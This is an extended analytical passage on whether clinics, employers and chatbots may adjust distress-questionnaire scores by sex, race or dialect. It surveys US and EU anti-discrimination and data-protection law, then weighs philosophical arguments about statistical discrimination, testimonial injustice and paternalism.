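Some psychologists have read Section 106 less strictly. Sackett and Wilk (1994) examined why and how scores are adjusted in *Within-Group Norming and Other Forms of Score Adjustment in Preemployment Testing*. According to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, they hold that the section specifically prohibits adjustments made afterwards just to even out hiring rates, but that an employer may take group membership into account if this demonstrably improves accuracy and doesn't widen the gap between the groups' selection rates. The outline adds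 that the section is open to interpretation, and that a strict reading would outlaw separate scoring systems for different groups.

The condition about selection rates limits this exception considerably. The National Academies found that a single prediction formula for the aptitude test slightly overrated Black applicants more often than it underrated them. Correcting this would therefore usually have lowered their scores and widened the gap, which the condition forbids.

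A correction for men who underreport distress might satisfy the condition. If men score lower than women on a depression screen, an employer who rejects high scorers will reject more women, and adding 2 points to every man's score would narrow the gap. But a frank man who lost the job because of those 2 points would have a strong claim, since the employer did exactly what the statute's wording describes.

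Case law on physical tests gives the looser reading some support. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, and a man who managed 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that such standards can be lawful if they place an equal burden on both sexes. An employer could argue that a man's 8 and a woman's 10 on a questionnaire likewise show equal distress. However, the court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, and the evidence that men and women report distress differently is much weaker than the evidence that they differ in strength. It is safer to change the test for everybody, for instance by removing a question about crying before any applicant takes it.

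### Women's pensions and true generalisations

In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that treating workers differently because of a generalisation about their sex can be unlawful even when the generalisation is true. The department made women pay almost 15 per cent more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and draw their pensions for longer. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but held that the higher contributions broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

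The Court based its reasoning on the word "individual" in the statute. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they would have paid the surcharge throughout their careers with no benefit in return. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone whom it doesn't fit. The department's inability to identify these women in advance was no defence, and a clinic likewise can't tell from a score which men underreport.

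The department argued that equal contributions make men subsidise women's pensions. Stevens replied that insurance always makes better risks subsidise worse ones. Fit employees subsidise unfit ones, he wrote, and that seems fairer than a subsidy between the sexes only because people are used to it.

An Arizona retirement plan took equal contributions from men and women but paid women less each month. A woman retiring at 65 would have received about $320, and a man with the same contributions about $354. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court held that this too was unlawful. An employer therefore can't avoid the rule by adjusting benefits instead of contributions. Similarly, changing the cut-off for each group has the same effect as changing the scores.

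Both cases concerned employers. They don't stop an insurance company from charging men and women different prices on the open market, which many American states allow. They also don't govern how a hospital treats patients or how a chatbot company treats users.

### The Harvard ruling and racial stereotypes

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because race may not operate as a stereotype. Chief Justice John Roberts objected to the assumption that students of the same race think alike. But he allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as they judge the applicant by "his or her experiences as an individual". By analogy, a clinician could consider what a patient says about racism or about keeping quiet,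 but couldn't infer either from the patient's race.

Whether the analogy is binding depends on the institution. The Constitution binds the University of North Carolina because it is public, while Harvard must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Lawyers expected the ruling to have a chilling effect on workplaces, although it applied to higher education (HR Dive, 2026).

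Most hospitals also receive federal money, so Title VI applies to them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, cites the Harvard ruling for the view that Title VI prohibits racial classifications that would be unconstitutional if a government used them. On that view, a hospital that added points to Black patients' scores would need a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method. The Court has not ruled on race in clinical scores, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a more accurate diagnosis qualifies.

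In December 2021, New York State told doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when choosing who should receive scarce Covid-19 drugs. White residents sued, but courts dismissed their cases because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the policy injured them, so no court decided whether it was lawful.

### Decision tools in American health care

The most specific American rule on group information in medicine is 45 CFR 92.210, which HHS, the federal health department, issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. Health providers and insurers that receive federal money have a continuing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to find patient care decision tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

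*HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the rule also covers tools that are not software, such as triage flowcharts. A paper depression questionnaire with separate cut-offs for mothers and fathers would probably be covered too. A clinic could keep using it, because the rule does not ban every tool that uses sex or race, but would have to consider whether the lower cut-off is justified and whom it might harm.

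In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi voided parts of the 2024 regulations, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists the affected provisions. Rule 92.210 is not among them and remains in force. HHS said at the time that it would continue to enforce the protections relating to race, national origin, age and disability, and to other aspects of sex discrimination.

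HHS made a more substantial change to its Title VI regulations in July 2026, when it removed disparate-impact liability. A practice has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike but harms one group more than others. The department said the old provisions encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

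The change also affects deliberate group adjustment. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that one deleted provision had let providers give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. A hospital could have cited that provision to defend raising the distress scores of an underserved minority. The deletion applies only to Title VI, so the duty to examine decision tools remains.

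### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact matters most for systems that make no group adjustment but misread one group. For example, a hiring system might wrongly classify African American English as angry and reject more Black applicants, even if nobody intended this. Title VII lets applicants challenge such a practice if it isn't job-related and necessary to the business, or if the employer refuses a less harmful alternative.

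The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would make such challenges much harder. The Office concluded that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they held employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. Under the Office's reading, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, while the applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it.

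The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC. An employer who relied on it could still lose in court. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion* (2026). National Law Review also reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 hiring-test guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

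Supporters of the change say disparate-impact rules push employers towards decisions based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Critics answer that some discrimination will become harder to detect. The National Health Law Program made this objection to the Justice Department's own Title VI rule in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*.

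None of this weakens section 106, which concerns intentional use of group membership. Federal agencies are now less likely to act against a system that unintentionally produces inaccurate scores for a group, but correcting those scores by race is as legally risky as before.

### Insurance prices and equal treatment in Europe

European Union law went further than *Manhart* and applied a similar rule to insurance sold to the public. A 2004 directive, a law that member states must put into effect, required insurers to charge men and women the same prices. But states could exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Young women, for example, often paid less for car insurance because they had fewer serious accidents.

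In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. It ruled on fairly narrow grounds, that an exemption with no time limit defeated the directive's purpose of equal treatment. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, had argued more broadly that sex merely stands in for habits and circumstances that insurers find harder to measure. The same objection applies to using sex as a stand-in for reticence.

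Finland used separate life expectancies for men and women to calculate lump-sum compensation for people injured at work, so a man received less than a woman of the same age with a similar injury. In *X* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this.

The equal treatment directives forbid discrimination by race or ethnic origin in employment, health care, education, and goods and services. They forbid sex discrimination in employment and most goods and services, and discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only in employment and training. States generally can't justify direct discrimination with accurate statistics. They can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

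The preamble to the 2004 directive says that differences in health care that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination. This clearly permits different normal ranges for a blood test, but less clearly permits different cut-offs for depression, because a habit of understating distress isn't a physical difference.

The Court has also considered a discrimination claim by someone outside the ethnic group concerned. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district because it associated the area with tampering. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read hers, and the Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. A user could make a similar argument if a chatbot wrongly assigned them to an ethnic group.

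### Inferring ethnicity and emotion under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some inferences even if no one acts on them. It prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, or data about health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care by someone bound to secrecy. The GDPR does not list sex among these sensitive categories.

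The Court of Justice reads the prohibition broadly. In a Lithuanian case from 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A service that guesses ethnicity from dialect therefore can't defend itself by showing that many of its guesses are wrong. Lawyers disagree about how far the prohibition extends, because a capable model can infer something sensitive from almost any text. A system that only interprets a dialect is easier to defend than one that stores or uses a guess about the writer's ethnicity.

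Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's guidelines, issued the same month, therefore say the ban covers systems that infer emotion from the way a person types, but not from the content of written text. This reading could be challenged, because the prohibition itself doesn't mention biometric data and the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

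The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act did not change the definition of emotion recognition. The amendments postponed the Act's main duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and emergency triage, from August 2026 to December 2027. These duties include managing risks, checking data for bias and providing human oversight. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process data on ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. A developer could therefore test whether a triage tool misses distress in one ethnic group without giving the finished tool any patient's ethnicity.

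### A hiring screen, a triage tool and a chatbot

The table applies these laws to three systems that assess distress. The entries are interpretations of the law, since courts have not ruled on any such system.

| System | Group adjustment | Dialect inference, then adjustment | Personal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring screen, US | Barred by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Barred | Restricted by disability law |
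| Hiring screen, EU | Barred by sex or ethnicity, with narrow exceptions | Barred in practice | Restricted by data protection |
| Hospital triage, US | Restricted, most of all by race | Restricted | Allowed |
| Hospital triage, EU | Probably barred by ethnicity, restricted by sex | Probably barred | Allowed with safeguards |
| General chatbot, US | Mostly unregulated | Mostly unregulated | Restricted in some states |
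| General chatbot, EU | Probably barred by ethnicity, restricted by sex | Probably barred | Needs explicit consent |

For an American hiring screen, the main uncertainty is whether applicants can bring a discrimination claim when the software gets their race wrong. If it guesses that a white applicant is Black and changes the score, the employer has still used race. But some lower courts have rejected claims based on a mistaken belief about someone's race, while other courts and the EEOC have accepted them. The National Law Review notes that Title VII applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure, so leaving the guess to a vendor's model doesn't help the employer.

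A personal baseline avoids section 106, but it requires a history of distress reports. American disability law bars employers from requesting that history before a job offer and limits such requests afterwards. In Europe the history is health data, and applicants can seldom consent freely when they might lose the job by refusing.

A hospital has the most freedom to compare patients with their own past reports, because keeping such records is part of ordinary care. Under rule 92.210, an American hospital would have to examine separate cut-offs by sex, but might be able to defend them with good evidence. Cut-offs by race are harder to defend because of Title VI. The law is less certain about dialect. A tool that explicitly estimates race from a patient's words has an input that measures race. If a language model makes the same estimate internally, as some do, the hospital may not know, and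 lawyers could disagree about how thoroughly it has to check.

In Europe, a hospital would struggle to justify adjusting triage scores by ethnicity, even if the adjustment helped a minority. Patients whose scores were not adjusted could argue that they waited longer because of their ethnicity. The hospital might defend the adjustment as positive action, which the race directive permits to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. That defence would at least require evidence that the group was disadvantaged, not just a belief that its members are stoical.

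American law covers general chatbots least. Title VII doesn't apply to a chatbot's conversations with users, and rule 92.210 applies only if a covered provider uses the chatbot in patient care. A law from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts, but a user would have to prove that their distress estimate would not have changed if not for their race and that the change impaired a contract. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by businesses, offers users a more promising claim because the state's highest court has applied it to an online service. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has stopped bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact.

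Some states regulate the personal baseline more closely than the group adjustment. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 generally requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and its definition of health data includes health information that an algorithm infers from other data. The act could cover a chatbot that keeps a record of a user's low moods, but a chatbot could add 2 points to every man's distress score without telling him or keeping any record.

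European law is stricter about both distress histories and guesses about ethnicity, requiring the user's explicit consent for each. Consent to the guess wouldn't necessarily make it lawful to adjust distress reports by ethnicity, because the equal treatment directives apply separately. Companies might argue that a free chatbot isn't a "service" under those directives, since EU law usually defines a service as something provided for payment, but advertising or data may count as payment. A chatbot that inferred a speaker's race from their accent could break the AI Act's ban on using biometric data for that purpose. Inferring sadness from tone of voice would generally be legal outside work and education, but the chatbot would have to tell the user.

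## Whether the adjustment is statistical discrimination, and whether it wrongs anyone

Economists define statistical discrimination as treating someone differently because of a generalisation about their group. A clinician who reads a man's score of 9 as an 11 but a woman's 9 as a 9, because men tend to understate their distress, meets that definition. The definition is morally neutral, so meeting it doesn't settle whether the adjustment is wrong. People who argue about group adjustment often confuse the two questions. A clinician who sets a lower depression cut-off for fathers out of concern for them may deny that this is discrimination, while a critic who shows that it is may think they have also shown it to be wrong.

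### The reply that the adjustment only repairs the questionnaire

A defender might answer that the questionnaire underestimates men's distress, as a faulty thermometer might read 2 degrees low. On this view, adding 2 points makes men's scores as accurate as everyone else's, and leaving them unadjusted would be the unequal treatment.

This would be right if every man underreported by exactly 2 points. Adding 2 would then be a conversion, like changing Fahrenheit to Celsius, and no man could complain that it didn't fit him. But in the first section's example, 2 points is only an average, and adding it makes the estimate worse for about 37 per cent of the group. The clinician adds it to each man's score because of what men generally do, so the adjustment is still statistical discrimination. The thermometer argument is at best a reason to think it justified.

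It can be a good reason. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson, 2020) gives two examples. A graduate school may treat a student's mentoring relationships with professors as a sign of initiative, although professors respond more readily to white men who seek them out. If the school ignores race and sex, it will overrate white men's initiative and underrate everyone else's. When Harvard was accused of giving Asian American applicants low personal ratings, it largely blamed people such as school counsellors, who may have written weaker letters for them. Eidelson argues that if Harvard was right about the letters, it may have wronged these applicants by failing to adjust for their ethnicity.

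In both examples, the distortion comes from somebody other than the applicant. Some distress scores are also distorted by something other than the person being scored, for instance when a questionnaire relies on crying or a language model misclassifies a dialect as anger. But when a man says less than he feels, the distortion comes from him, and correcting it means judging that he is hiding something or doesn't know how he feels. He has grounds to object to that, whereas an applicant has little reason to object when a university discounts a counsellor's bias.

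### Two men who say the same thing

Suppose two men belong to a group that underreports distress by 2 points on average. Both tell a clinic, "I'm fine, just a bit tired." The clinic, which knows nothing else about them, scores each message as 9 out of 30 and adds 2 points. One man is stoic and has a true distress of 13, while the other is frank and has a true distress of 9. The table shows three ways the clinic might respond to an adjusted score of 10 or more.

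| What the clinic does | The stoic | The frank man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones to offer support | Gets a call he needs | Gets a call he doesn't need |
| Refuses a place on a self-help course for mild distress | Loses a place that would not have helped him enough | Loses a place that suited him |
| Sends a crisis team to his home without his agreement | Has help forced on him | Has unnecessary help forced on him |

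Without the adjustment, both men would stay at 9 and none of this would happen. The adjustment cuts the error in the stoic's score from 4 points to 2 but adds a 2-point error to the frank man's. The clinic has the same evidence in all three rows, so anyone who thinks the crisis team is worse than the phone call needs a reason besides the quality of the evidence.

### Treating people as individuals

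The frank man might complain that the clinic judged him as a member of a group and not as an individual. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, shows that this complaint is too broad if it applies to every judgement based on group membership. A lost child in a supermarket who sees someone in uniform and expects help is judging a stranger by a group, but does nothing wrong. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity. To avoid it, a critic has to explain which group judgements are objectionable.

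The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition that avoids the problem. As Beeghly quotes it, we treat a person as an individual if we take into account all the relevant information reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". At this clinic, the group's tendency is relevant and no other relevant information is available. The clinic therefore treats the two men as individuals only if it takes the tendency into account, and the frank man has no complaint. He would have one if the clinic had his past scores and ignored them.

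This definition hardly distinguishes the phone call from the crisis team, except that a clinic can reasonably be expected to find out more before doing something drastic. Beeghly also objects that the definition applies to a cup in a cupboard as well as to a person, so it can't explain why we owe such care to people in particular, and that it excuses some bigots. A man raised in a closed sect, with no better information within his reach, might see gay protesters and think them degenerate. Beeghly thinks he still wrongs them. By the same reasoning, the definition would excuse a doctor whose only training was a table of ethnic stereotypes about pain.

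Eidelson argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they partly shape their own lives. Anyone who judges them must therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of their choices, where it is relevant and available, and must not treat their future choices as already settled. This doesn't rule out generalisations, as he argued earlier in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). On his view, an inference from someone's race fails to respect their individuality when it leads us to neglect evidence of how they have shaped their own life.

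The clinic has only one sentence from each man, so it overlooks no such evidence. But suppose its records show that the frank man spent a year in therapy learning to say how he feels. Adding 2 points to his score would ignore something he worked to achieve. The stoic may also have decided long ago to bear his troubles quietly. If so, taking that decision seriously means expecting his "I'm fine" to be an understatement. Eidelson's view would then support raising the stoic's score and leaving the frank man's alone, because of each man's own history. It also counts against the crisis team, since Eidelson holds that respecting autonomy includes respecting a competent person's right to refuse medical treatment.

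The view fits less well when a person's manner isn't a choice. A man with a naturally flat manner may sound less distressed than he is. A clinic that misjudges him makes a serious mistake, but it's hard to say which of his choices it has failed to respect.

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, think that treating someone as an individual depends on agency, meaning a person's capacity to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. They describe a man whose opioid addiction has destroyed his capacity for autonomous choice. A shop manager who rejects his job application because of behaviour she has seen still treats him as an individual, but she wouldn't if she rejected him because of a racial stereotype. Their test is whether the evidence bears on how this person is likely to act. A father in an emergency room who grabs the first person in a white coat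 passes the test, because being a doctor explains both the coat and the readiness to help a sick child. An admissions officer who guesses an applicant's race from his name and infers that the applicant may commit crimes fails it.

A bare correlation between being a man and underreporting would probably fail this test. It would be different if the two men were pilots who could lose their licences by reporting depression, since each would then have a reason to underreport. Munch and Knudsen also think a person can make the opposite mistake and overlook that people are acting together. Suppose a fire crew agreed after a bad night that everyone would tell the doctor they were fine. A doctor who took each "I'm fine" as one firefighter's own opinion would misunderstand all of them.

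Munch and Knudsen treat such failures first as mistakes in reasoning, which become moral wrongs when they are also unfair or violate someone's autonomy. A man who concludes from a stereotype about his own race that he will commit a crime reasons badly, but it isn't clear that he wrongs anyone. Their account therefore needs other principles to explain why the crisis team is worse than the phone call. It also applies more easily to inferring that a man is holding back, which is something he does, than to inferring that he is sad.

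Beeghly concludes that the complaint of not being treated as an individual always depends on some other ethical objection, and the frank man's case supports this. The clinic misjudges him by the same 2 points whether it phones him or refuses him a place on the course, but only the refusal gives him much to complain about.

### Demeaning messages and patterns of unfairness

One objection is that the adjustment demeans people. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that racial profiling by the police is wrong because it sends a demeaning message about Black Americans, given what race means in American culture. Mogensen discusses this view, among others, in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*.

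On this approach, the two men's group matters, and so does whether the clinic raises or lowers their scores. A nurse who discounts a Black patient's pain repeats an old insult. A clinic that adds 2 points to men's depression scores implies that men hide their feelings, which some men may resent but which hardly ranks them below anyone else. Adding points could still be demeaning if the group's members had long been told that they didn't understand their own feelings. How the clinic uses the score also matters, because a crisis team's visit is more visible to neighbours than a phone call.

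It is harder for this approach to explain why secret adjustments would be wrong. If a chatbot adds 2 points to a distress score without telling anyone, it isn't obvious who receives a message. Mogensen notes that philosophers who oppose racial profiling have had trouble explaining what is wrong with it when the public doesn't know about it.

Mogensen argues that it is always somewhat unfair to rely on a generalisation about a trait that society assigns to people, such as race. On its own, this unfairness is mild, and other reasons can easily outweigh it. Many people accept that young men pay more for car insurance, for example. The unfairness becomes serious when the act is part of a pattern of similar acts that together do grave harm, as with police profiling of Black Americans. This account could also explain why few people saw an injustice in 2002 when profiles of the unidentified Beltway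 sniper described him as white.

If reporting tendencies count as traits of this kind of group, the clinic is slightly unfair to the frank man in all three cases, and the benefit to the stoic easily justifies the phone call. Losing the place on the course would be a more serious injustice if members of his group often lost jobs, benefits or custody of their children through similar guesses. It is hard to decide which pattern an adjustment belongs to, because the same 2 points might help make up for years of neglect by doctors or add to years of unwanted visits from officials.

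### The report as testimony

A distress report is also a statement that a person expects a clinic to believe. In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) examines cases in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. In one example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, a man dismisses a woman's well-founded suspicion of murder as "female intuition".

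When the clinic adds 2 points to the men's scores, it gives less credibility to their reports that they are fine. Fricker considers this an injustice only if prejudice causes it. Listeners have a duty to match credibility to the evidence, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker thinks they need reliable generalisations about social groups to do so. If good studies show that men underreport distress, and the clinician relies on those studies in good faith, a man who reported his distress accurately is unlucky but not a victim of testimonial injustice.

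A clinician who believes in a reporting gap that doesn't exist may also be innocent. Fricker describes a philosopher who gives a man's views on ethics too little weight because a website listed him under medical sciences, when he was a medical ethicist. The philosopher's mistake does him no injustice. But a belief can stop being innocent. The encyclopedia retells the story of a boy from an isolated community who grows up thinking that women are bad at abstract thought. Once he studies beside able women at university, he can no longer hold that belief without prejudice. A nurse might innocently believe a textbook that says some group exaggerates its pain, but she would not be innocent if she ignored good evidence against the claim.

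Several philosophers think Fricker's test misses some wrongs. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (Lackey, 2018) argues that matching credibility to the evidence isn't enough. In one of Lackey's cases, the men in a research team give women exactly the credibility they deserve but give themselves and other men too much, so a woman who disagrees with a man still loses the argument. Adjusting distress scores can have the same effect. Suppose the clinic has one appointment left, and a woman who reports accurately scores 10. The clinic believes her completely but gives the appointment to the frank man, because the adjustment has raised his score from 9 to 11.

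Prejudice may also wrong someone without producing a mistake. Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, imagines Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent. A colleague is prejudiced against Black people and in favour of the upper class. The two prejudices cancel out, so the colleague believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence warrants, but Luzzi argues that Kelly still suffers an injustice because prejudice shaped the judgement. A nurse might likewise think that the frank man's ethnic group exaggerates and that men hide their feelings, and so leave his score at 9. The score would be right, so checking its accuracy could not reveal what was wrong with how she reached it.

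Luzzi argues that the frank man is wronged even if he has lost nothing, just as you are wronged when someone steals your passwords and offers them for sale but finds no buyer. This argument is persuasive when the nurse's beliefs are prejudices, but it doesn't apply to an adjustment based on careful research.

Luzzi's earlier paper, *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, concerns listeners who accept what someone says as true but, out of prejudice, deny that the person knows it. This helps separate two reasons for doubting "I'm fine". The clinic might think that men know how they feel and hide it, or that men don't know how they feel. Either belief could explain adding 2 points. A therapist who held the second belief might conclude after a long interview that the frank man is fine, and still treat his saying so as a lucky guess.

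In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, Davis (2016) argues that giving someone too much credibility can also be an injustice. In one example, a man in a shop asks a woman where to find dryer sheets. She tells him that she doesn't work there, and he replies that he knows, but she's a woman. Davis thinks the man treats her as interchangeable with any other woman.

When the clinic adds points to "I'm fine", it credits the men with hidden distress rather than special knowledge, so the adjustment isn't quite an excess of credibility. But the complaint about being treated as interchangeable still applies, because any member of the group who sent the same words would have received the same 2 points. A clinic would come even closer to Davis's examples if it asked the frank man to explain why people like him hide their feelings. Davis's argument is less convincing against a well-measured reporting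 gap, because the stereotypes in those examples are unreliable. Treating people as interchangeable also can't be wrong in itself, since any shared cut-off treats everyone with the same score alike.

### Overriding "I'm fine"

When a man says he is fine, he often means both that he isn't very distressed and that he doesn't want help. Evidence that his group underreports distress bears only on the first. The stoic's distress really is 13, but he may still not want to discuss it with a stranger, and that is normally for him to decide.

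The objection that upward correction is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's wishes for their own good, therefore applies to the stoic man as well as the frank one. It would apply even if the correction were perfectly accurate. Munch and Knudsen make the related point that someone can fully understand what another person has consented to or refused, and still wrong that person by thinking it doesn't matter.

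The phone call largely escapes this objection because both men can decline the offer. It could still become disrespectful if the clinic kept calling after they had declined. And if the caller treats "I'm fine" as a typical sign of hidden distress, the frank man can't reassure the clinic, because insisting that he is well only makes it more worried. To avoid this, the clinic needs to decide in advance what he could say to convince it.

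The objection also applies to sending the crisis team. If the stoic were close to suicide, many people would accept some intervention without his agreement, at least until someone could find out whether he could decide for himself. Severe depression can distort judgement, so a refusal isn't always a considered choice, and too strict a rule against interference could lead to deaths. But the reason to intervene should be something about this man, such as a plan he has mentioned. The 2 points are based only on his group, and adding them would also result in the team being sent to the frank man.

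### How much evidence the stakes require

Some philosophers defend moral encroachment, the view that a belief requires stronger evidence if it would wrong or harm someone were it false. Rima Basu suggests that members of historically oppressed groups may depend more than others on outside validation for their self-respect. If so, misjudging them may do more damage, which on this view is a reason to demand better evidence. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss extends the idea to beliefs about what is probably true, and argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics.

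We can calculate when the demand for evidence would make a difference to the two men. Suppose that every level of distress was equally likely before they wrote, and that individual reporting habits have a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the first section. The chance that a man who reports 9 has a true distress of at least 10 is then 37 per cent if the clinic ignores his group, and 63 per cent if it allows for the group's tendency.

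The clinic might reasonably decide that a 25 per cent chance justifies a phone call, in which case it should call everyone who scores 9, whatever their group. It might require a 95 per cent chance before sending a crisis team, in which case it should send one to neither man. Knowing which group each man belongs to changes the decision only if the required chance lies between 37 and 63 per cent, as it might for the place on the course.

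These conclusions don't depend on moral encroachment. A critic of that view can say that the clinic should believe there is a 63 per cent chance in every case, and that the stakes only affect what it should do. Moral encroachment also doesn't clearly favour leaving the scores alone, because falsely believing that a man is fine can do serious harm. If both beliefs need strong evidence, the clinic should hold neither based on one message, and should ask him another question.

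### The cost of leaving reports alone

A clinic that refuses to adjust also treats some people worse than others. If it offers support at a score of 10, a typical member of the underreporting group needs a true distress of 12 to qualify. The stoic would get no call, although he is more distressed than many people who would get one. He has a complaint much like that of Eidelson's applicants with biased letters, even though nobody has insulted him or applied a rule that mentions his group.

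This is the strongest argument for group adjustment. When the gap is well established and the clinic is only offering help, an unnecessary phone call to the frank man seems a small burden to accept in order to reach the stoic. The argument is weaker if the clinic has the resources to lower the cut-off for everyone, which would reach the stoic without any assumption about his group. It does not support taking away the frank man's place on the course.

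Another defence of group adjustment is that nobody can judge people without generalising. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Beeghly quotes, doubts that it is wrong to rely on sound generalisations that have exceptions. Eidelson, drawing on a similar example of Schauer's, compares a ban on certain breeds of dog with a law that requires a safety test for every dog. The testing law still generalises, because it singles out dogs and not cats, even though it seems to treat each dog individually. We also need generalisations to interpret information about a person. When a clinic compares the stoic's 9 with his usual 3, it assumes that reporting habits are fairly stable, which isn't true of everybody.

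Schauer's point refutes the claim that generalising is wrong in itself, but it doesn't make all generalisations equally good for judging the two men. Their past reports might show which of them is the stoic, but their group can't, because they both belong to it. The frank man can also dispute a claim about his own habits, for example by describing what he told his doctor the last time he was unwell. He can't dispute a claim about his group this way, because it can be true of the group even though it is wrong about him.
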